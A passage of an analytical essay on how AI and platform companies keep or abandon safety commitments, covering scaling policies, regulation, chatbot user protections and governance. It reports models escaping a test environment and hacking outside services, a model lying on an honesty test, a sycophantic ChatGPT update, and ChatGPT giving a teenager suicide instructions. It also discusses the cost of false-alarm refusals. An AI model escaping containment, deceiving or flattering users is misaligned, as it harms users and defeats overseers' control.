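| July 2023 | OpenAI promises computing power for alignment | Six months after Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment |
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts its policy | Six days before Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adopts its framework | A month after its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and he returned |
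| April 2025 | OpenAI adds the clause about rivals | Two weeks after a funding deal of up to $40 billion, part of which depended on a new corporate structure; one day before a major model release |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | Same day as a major model release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral pause commitment | Twelve days after it announced $30 billion in new funding; during a dispute with the Pentagon |

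These dates are consistent with a commercial explanation but are weak evidence for it, because a company that raises money every six months is never more than three months from a funding round. Companies also received new investment around the time they made new promises. Anthropic, for example, published its policy just before Amazon's investment. Karnofsky had been pushing for the 2026 change for about a year, so the February funding round did not give him the idea, although it may have affected when the company agreed.

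Competition is a better-supported cause, because both companies name it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a company may worry about rivals because it would lose customers to them or because it thinks they would build more dangerous models. Anthropic cites the danger, and the timing can't show whether losing customers also mattered.

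### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic says that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to study the most advanced models.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company decided that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to pause, which would greatly harm the company and, in his view, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. He also considered the highest requirements impossible to meet in time. They implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought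 the models might well need that protection within two years. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky also did not expect a pause to persuade others to stop. Developers may spend a long time unable to show whether their models are safe or dangerous, and a company that paused in that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. He thought some rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity.

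This argument is serious and doesn't depend on Anthropic caring only about money. Its weakest point is the one about distorted judgement. The pressure came from letting the company decide whether it had crossed its own threshold, and an independent assessor could reduce that pressure without ending the commitment to pause. Karnofsky also has a personal interest in the company's success, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president.

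How well the rest of the argument works depends on how close the rivals are and how careful they are. Anthropic's newer policy recognises this with competitor-contingent commitments of its own. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
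- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall safety, delaying if necessary.

If Anthropic instead has three close rivals and one of them is careless, neither promise would require a delay, although this is probably the most likely situation. A single holdout can also keep Meta's limits for teenagers at the weaker level. But a court can check whether TikTok has signed an agreement, whereas Anthropic judges for itself how advanced and careful its competitors are.

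Anthropic also decides what counts as highly capable. In July 2026 it clarified that one part of the definition is met only if AI progress accelerates. That part would not apply if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. Anthropic argued that a steady pace is a strong reason to expect the trend to continue, and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define. The company can still pause voluntarily, and wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

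### What critics say

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few details of who promised what. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that an early proposal he had worked on with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recommended an escape clause in case other developers rushed ahead.

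Anthropic never gave up its right to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, but readers could reasonably take the policy's central promise as unconditional. A critic discussing *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had already predicted that the company would not pause in practice. If a company can withdraw a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome, the commitment gives outsiders little protection, even if it changes what staff work on in the meantime.

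Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, sees a wider pattern. Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the threshold did not apply to coding models. This was a poor excuse, because users of a coding tool may depend heavily on its honesty. Gallagher also quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for expensive training would not accept the delay.

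Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, accuses AI companies in general of racing to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, while acknowledging its great risks. A company can consistently warn about a technology while building it if it believes that others would build it less carefully, but a company that wanted profits and a good reputation would also do both. A binding promise to pause would have helped outsiders tell which motive a company had.

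### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. They used public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

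| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Axios notes that several of the experts also have strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, a French company that lets customers download and modify its models, told Axios that the grading method penalised this approach. A different panel could well have graded the companies differently, and small gaps, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, are not meaningful.

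Two findings depend less on the panel's opinions because anyone can check them by comparing the documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Those four and xAI also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached, although some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

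### What the law requires

Two state laws help explain why developers' safety frameworks could become fuller while their promises to pause became weaker. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to pause at a particular level of risk.

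The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework. The code comes closest to a pause commitment, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

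Companies can also limit what they promise in the documents the law covers. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the California and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required.

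Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment without changing the document it had written for California. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise its legal duties. A company sincere about safety might also write cautiously if a regulator can fine it for missing a goal. Either way, a law that enforces commitments companies choose for themselves gives them a reason to commit to less.

California's penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than half an hour of revenue for Anthropic, which was approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote. The EU can fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million at that rate. Only the European fine would make H in the keep-or-drop rule large enough to matter much on its own.

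Stricter rules would be hard to write. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher prefers the US approach to accounting standards, which an expert body writes under a regulator's supervision.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

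OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Six months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like OpenAI's safety framework. The pause is some evidence against his view, since the framework required safeguards during development for a model rated Critical. But the pause was short, and work on products continued. By September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards.

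The pause also followed an embarrassing accident, after which Reason's theory and the keep-or-drop rule would both predict more protection. In its announcement, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments that had made work on the new safeguards more urgent. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which may be true of some of the engineering.

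OpenAI's wider changes have been mixed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before a share listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that specialists in each risk now reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August the company also asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. Such a law could make the whole industry safer, and it would also help OpenAI commercially by making rivals pay for a safeguard that OpenAI had already adopted.

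### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by commercial motives. In February 2026, the same week it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude because it wanted to keep its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other defence contractors.

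Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that it does not drop every safeguard that costs it money. The contract was worth only about 1% of a year's revenue, but the threat to other sales made refusing much riskier. The simplest explanation for the refusal is its leaders' beliefs. Refusing may also have helped Anthropic attract customers and staff who care about such safeguards, although nobody has measured that benefit.

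In the same week, Anthropic's leaders kept the company's limits on military use and dropped its commitment to pause. One possible reason is that the military limits put some sales at risk, while a long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. But Anthropic's stated beliefs lead to the same choice. Refusing to let Claude guide an autonomous weapon prevents that use of Claude whatever rivals do, whereas Anthropic thought that pausing when rivals did not might make the world less safe. The refusal therefore shows that Anthropic will sometimes risk sales to keep a safeguard, but not how much it would risk.

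Anthropic's limits on military use were also narrower than the dispute might suggest. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses and later sought defence work. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

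## User protections in AI chatbots

AI developers also have safeguards against kinds of harm that have already happened. A chatbot may refuse to make sexual images of a real person, limit what it discusses with a 14-year-old, suggest a break after a long session, or avoid acting like a romantic partner. These measures resemble social platforms' safeguards more than the measures in frontier safety frameworks do. They affect one user at a time, and if they reduce use, the company's core metrics fall. When a measure fails, the person harmed can talk to a reporter or sue.

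Social platforms mostly add safeguards as separate features, but much of a chatbot's protection comes from tendencies the model learned in training. A developer can accidentally weaken these tendencies without removing anything its staff would recognise as a safeguard.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In early 2023, a few months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI began tracking how often people used it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the tracking was controversial at first, and that some staff could not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure, and the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's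 default model.

Engineers made many versions of the update and tested the best few on a small number of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it, according to four employees. But the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought that HH flattered users and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April anyway.

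OpenAI explained the technical cause of the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

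An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer does, at 7.5 to 6.5. Training starts to favour flattery once user ratings count for more than a third. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, so the case resembles the gradual erosion that Rasmussen described more than a decision to give up a safeguard.

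OpenAI released HH deliberately, however, because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some had said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never put its concern into a formal test report. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

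Users immediately complained about absurd praise, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It returned to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The withdrawal therefore restored only part of the earlier protection.

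The evidence on this case is unusually good because OpenAI's account and those of its employees agree on most points. The company put a measure of use first, which helped outweigh a staff warning about HH, a version of its model. Users also said they preferred HH's answers, so a company that cared only about pleasing its customers might have made the same mistake. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

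### Protections after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and began writing to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and its last replies included practical instructions for suicide. He died on 11 April. OpenAI had not yet released HH, the update it later withdrew, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

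His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company has denied their allegations but acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some people would have become ill anyway.

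New protections for teenagers came within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions on 11 September 2025, and a Senate committee scheduled a hearing on chatbot harms for 16 September, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*. On the day of the hearing, Altman announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. If a teenager was considering suicide, the company would try to reach the parents or, if it couldn't and harm was imminent, the authorities. It would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and treat doubtful cases as under 18.

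These rules followed a lawsuit, but OpenAI had started on other protections before the suit. Its head of safety systems presented work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June, and in early August the company launched GPT-5, a model that flattered users less. In October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. That month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that a further update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

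### The user target and the plan for adult content

Some users found the new, safer model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the messages described them to the Times.

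In the middle of the same month, Altman said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. This would lift a long-standing restriction. In 2020, OpenAI staff had worried about Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Many users fell in love with their artificial companions, and some were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

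The growth target may not have led to the adult-content plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not give the exact date of Turley's October message, so the target may have come after Altman's announcement. Altman had also written in September that an adult who asked for flirtatious talk should get it. OpenAI's leaders therefore already had a reason to loosen its rules, though the target could have made the company more eager to do so.

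A target for daily users does not necessarily require harmful use, since someone who asks for one recipe adds as much to the daily count as someone who talks for eight hours. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more. OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The danger is that making a chatbot warmer and more flattering is an easy way to bring people back, as happened with HH six months earlier.

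OpenAI never launched the adult mode. It delayed the feature twice, and in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* a spokesperson attributed one delay to work that mattered to more users. In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September the feature still had no launch date and the existing limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

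The investors' objections show that outside funders do not always favour growth. In terms of the keep-or-drop rule, they may have thought a scandal would cost OpenAI more than erotic chats would earn. It is unclear how much their view mattered compared with the views of staff and advisers.

OpenAI had also accepted a small loss of users in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. It had tried to retire the model once before but relented after protests. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which it estimated at 100,000 people. The number may be several times higher, because the Times put ChatGPT's daily use in the hundreds of millions. Either way, OpenAI stopped yielding to protests only once few people still used the model.

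### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began using its age-prediction system in January 2026. On 18 August it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version reminds teenagers to take breaks and reminds them that they are talking to software. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These protections are on by default, unlike Instagram's reminder to take a break, which hardly any teenagers switched on.

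The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested how well the default worked by running more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. The results, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*, were mixed at best.

| Protection | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Refusal of explicit sexual roleplay | Held up |
| Referrals to help in a crisis | Missing in more than a quarter of the cases that needed one |
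| Alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | None from more than a dozen new accounts, even after explicit conversations |
| Study Hours, which start chats in a tutoring mode | Teenagers could leave the mode by deleting a short prefix |
| Reminders not to shortcut homework | Appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT did the homework in all 80 |
| Moving suspected teenagers out of adult accounts | Never happened, even after testers wrote that they were 13 |

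ChatGPT completed about 80% of the homework assignments before the launch and slightly more afterward. OpenAI says the button that shows students the answer gives teenagers agency. The button also avoids the risk of losing students, who could turn to another chatbot if ChatGPT withheld the answer.

The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. That judgement depends partly on how heavily the institute weighs rare but terrible failures. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the new settings, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. OpenAI told the institute that parents' and teenagers' accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This may explain some of the missing alerts, but several of the test accounts had been linked for longer. On another account,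 which testers used for weeks, two alerts arrived, each within an hour of testing on its topic. Neither was repeated, although testers ran 450 prompts on that account and psychiatrists had judged 251 of them serious enough to need a crisis resource.

OpenAI has nevertheless kept adding rules. On 31 October 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would cut the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives under-18s and publish a safety report in 2027. OpenAI's protections for teenagers have therefore lasted and grown for more than a year since the Raine lawsuit, as further lawsuits and continued scrutiny have encouraged the company to act. The tests suggest that teenagers' actual protection has improved more slowly than OpenAI's promises have expanded.

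### Grok and sexual images

Former employees describe a more deliberate choice at Elon Musk's xAI. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that xAI loosened its limits on sexual material as Musk tried to make its chatbot, Grok, more popular. They spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents.

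xAI originally told staff who reviewed training material to skip sexual content, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed this rule for at least some teams. One worker who dealt with Grok's image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. xAI also released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion whose instructions were to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". OpenAI's rules for teenagers are meant to prevent the kind of emotional dependence that Ani's instructions encouraged.

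Musk championed a new core metric, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. The timing suggests that the metric alone did not cause the change, because xAI had asked employees to accept work with sexual material several weeks before Musk became a constant presence there, after leaving his government job in May 2025. His beliefs offer another explanation. A former employee said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Loosening restrictions could have served both this belief and his desire for a more popular chatbot.

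X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that xAI's image-editing tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known images, a method that would not catch a newly edited photograph. In December xAI built the tools into X, so anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok then generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre is a campaign group and its figures are estimates, but the failure would be serious even if they were much too high.

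Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and several countries blocked Grok. PBS reported that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit images. She said Grok had kept producing them after confirming that she did not consent. xAI first restricted image generation to paying users, which critics called a way to profit from the abuse. X then announced that it would block edits showing real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images were illegal, and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. The Post found that US users could still make such images in the app after the announcement. X had likewise kept its option to report political misinformation only in Europe, where dropping it carried a legal risk.

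Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok refused illegal requests and that the company immediately fixed any failure caused by users tricking it. His denial was narrower than the accusation, since many of the images showed people in revealing clothes rather than naked. He and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions about the former employees' account. That account is consistent across several people and supported by documents, but it remains largely one-sided.

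Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. This increase does not prove that weaker safeguards attracted the new users, because the scandal also publicised the app. Better evidence on the commercial stakes came later in 2026, after xAI's parent, SpaceX, listed its shares. Two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual or other adult material, according to Herald Business. If they were right, broad limits on sexual content would now cost xAI much more than before it attracted those users. In the keep-or-drop rule, g grows after a company drops a safeguard and builds its business on what the safeguard had prevented.

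Most of that traffic may be lawful, so it doesn't show that the January limits on images of real people have failed. It is uncertain whether X and xAI still enforce those limits consistently. xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal, but Herald Business gave some reason for doubt when it reported that the company's safety team, which had about six members in late 2025, had since shrunk. The companies loosened their safeguards after their owner pushed for more use, and partly restored them after an incident and legal pressure.

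### Character.AI's rule for under-18s

Character.AI, whose users create and talk to artificial characters, went further than OpenAI or xAI. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that time. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also introduced age checks and promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories.

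Character.AI decided to ban children from talking to its chatbots after lawsuits over alleged harm to children and growing pressure from lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The company's business was also changing. Its founders had left for Google in 2024, and a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had added video feeds and other features since June 2025. Anand said the share of users under 18 had been falling, and eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* put it at about 10% of 20 million monthly users. The ban would therefore have affected a smaller share of users than it once would have, though the legal pressure explains its timing better.

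The ban's effect on use is less clear. If every declared teenager had left, the company would have lost about 2 million monthly users, but some may have stayed for the videos and stories. Time spent could have fallen by more than 10% if teenagers chatted for longer than adults did. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cites Similarweb's estimate of 184 million website visits a month, but that estimate is from before the full ban, so it doesn't show how much use changed afterward.

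False ages make the ban's drawbacks and benefits harder to judge. As Character.AI prepared the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false date of birth. A teenager who had done so would not be counted in the 10%, and would keep access unless the new age checks worked. The company had begun enforcing the ban by November 2025, but reports from that month do not show how many teenagers it kept out or whether it remained as strict through 2026. No court had ordered the ban when Character.AI announced it, so the company had more freedom to reverse it than Meta has under its consent judgment.

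### When refusals serve users badly

Some loosening is an improvement. A novelist may need help with a story in which a character dies by suicide. Refusing that request protects nobody, and the novelist may get no explanation. Altman gave this kind of story as an example of what ChatGPT should help an adult write. OpenAI's internal phrase for the principle was "Treat our adult users like adults". During the earlier debate over Replika, some OpenAI employees had argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

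False alarms become a bigger problem when few users are at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of everyone else, it would correctly flag about 504,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million. If it then refused to continue or became noticeably colder, about 16 people would be treated this way unnecessarily for each one it might protect.

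The result depends heavily on which users the safeguard is meant to protect. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. With the same detection rates and 5% of users at risk, ChatGPT would correctly flag 36 million people and wrongly flag 7.6 million. Not all of those 36 million would come to harm, so someone who favours fewer refusals could still object. The disagreement would then be about how much inconvenience a possible crisis justifies, as well as how badly the filter is tuned.

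A company can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Efforts to correct excessive refusals should achieve both. The reported result also weakens the assumption that a firm must give up protection to become more useful, at least when it has a better model to offer.

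OpenAI did not show that its planned loosening in October 2025 would meet the same standard. Altman said the company had dealt with the serious problems, but in the same month the Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Turley also complained that the model failed to connect with users, which is a different problem from refusing harmless requests. The argument fits xAI even less well. If a stranger wants to use a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, she gains nothing from a more permissive chatbot, and the company can treat the stranger like an adult while still taking her interests into account.

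## Company structures meant to keep safety goals in place

If a firm's safeguards follow its goals, a founder who wants the safeguards to last can try to commit the firm to its goals in advance. The usual method is to give people who don't gain from growth, such as outside experts, a charity or a trust, a lasting say in the firm's decisions. When growth falls short, managers care more about lost activity, but a trustee who owns no shares won't necessarily do so. A trustee can also consider harm to strangers, which the keep-or-drop rule leaves out.

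These structures differ in power. Some can only advise, while others control a team or a budget. A few can overrule the company's decision about a user's post or block a product release. The most powerful can appoint and remove directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. How long a structure lasts depends mainly on who can abolish it.

| Structure | The most it can do | Who can end or bypass it |
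|---|---|---|
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Advise | Twitter's managers |
| Facebook's civic integrity team | Design and propose safeguards | Facebook's managers |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Overrule Meta on particular posts | Meta, by rewriting its rules or ending its funding |
| OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Halt a release; appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation's own directors, under the eye of two state attorneys general |
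| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint and remove most directors | A large majority of shareholders; employees can also overrule it on one seat |

### Advisers and teams at Twitter and Facebook

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. It grew to about 100 outside groups and experts, who gave unpaid advice on subjects such as child abuse, suicide and hate speech. The council could not veto anything, and managers could ignore its advice. Wired reported in 2019 that members had complained of going months without hearing from the company.

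Three members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council resigned in early December 2022, six weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, saying that users were becoming less safe. Days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before its members were due to meet company staff. Twitter wrote that the council was not the best structure for getting outside advice. That may have been true of such a large volunteer body, but Musk never replaced it. In October he had promised a new council with diverse views and said that Twitter would reinstate no accounts until it met. He reinstated Donald Trump's account in November, and the new council never met. Nobody outside the company had a right to make Twitter keep the old council or honor Musk's promises about the new one.

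Facebook's civic integrity team had more practical influence because its members worked on the product and could build and test safeguards themselves. Time reported in 2021 that the team's leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, had asked members to put the public's interest ahead of Facebook's. Facebook dispersed the team in December 2020. Frances Haugen, a former member, said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. Guy Rosen replied that Facebook had merged the team into a larger group so that it could apply the team's methods beyond elections.

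In Cyert and March's theory, a goal counts within a firm partly because some group keeps defending it. If the firm merges that group into other teams, its members report to managers with other targets, and the goal can lose its defenders even if every member keeps a job. OpenAI's alignment team was similarly vulnerable because the executives who created it also controlled its budget and could dissolve it. The team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised.

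### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board stronger legal protection. The board hears appeals over posts that Meta has removed or left up, and it took its first cases in 2020. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. The trust pays the board's members and staff through a separate company. The trustees may remove a member for misconduct but not for a decision about a post.

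Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them. The board has no power over safety staffing or the systems that rank posts. It decides at most dozens of cases a year, whereas Meta was removing millions of items a day in 2024.

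Meta did not need its Oversight Board's consent in January 2025, when it ended US fact-checking and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking, but in April it criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. In the same decisions, the board overruled Meta on three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain but let two disputed posts about transgender people stay up.

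The board was independent enough to criticise Meta and overturn its decisions. But it applies Meta's rules to individual posts, so it can't do much when Meta rewrites those rules. Meta can also decline to add money once the trust has spent what it has.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, kept it under the nonprofit board's control, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The cap would have mattered only if AI became extremely profitable, so it did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure.

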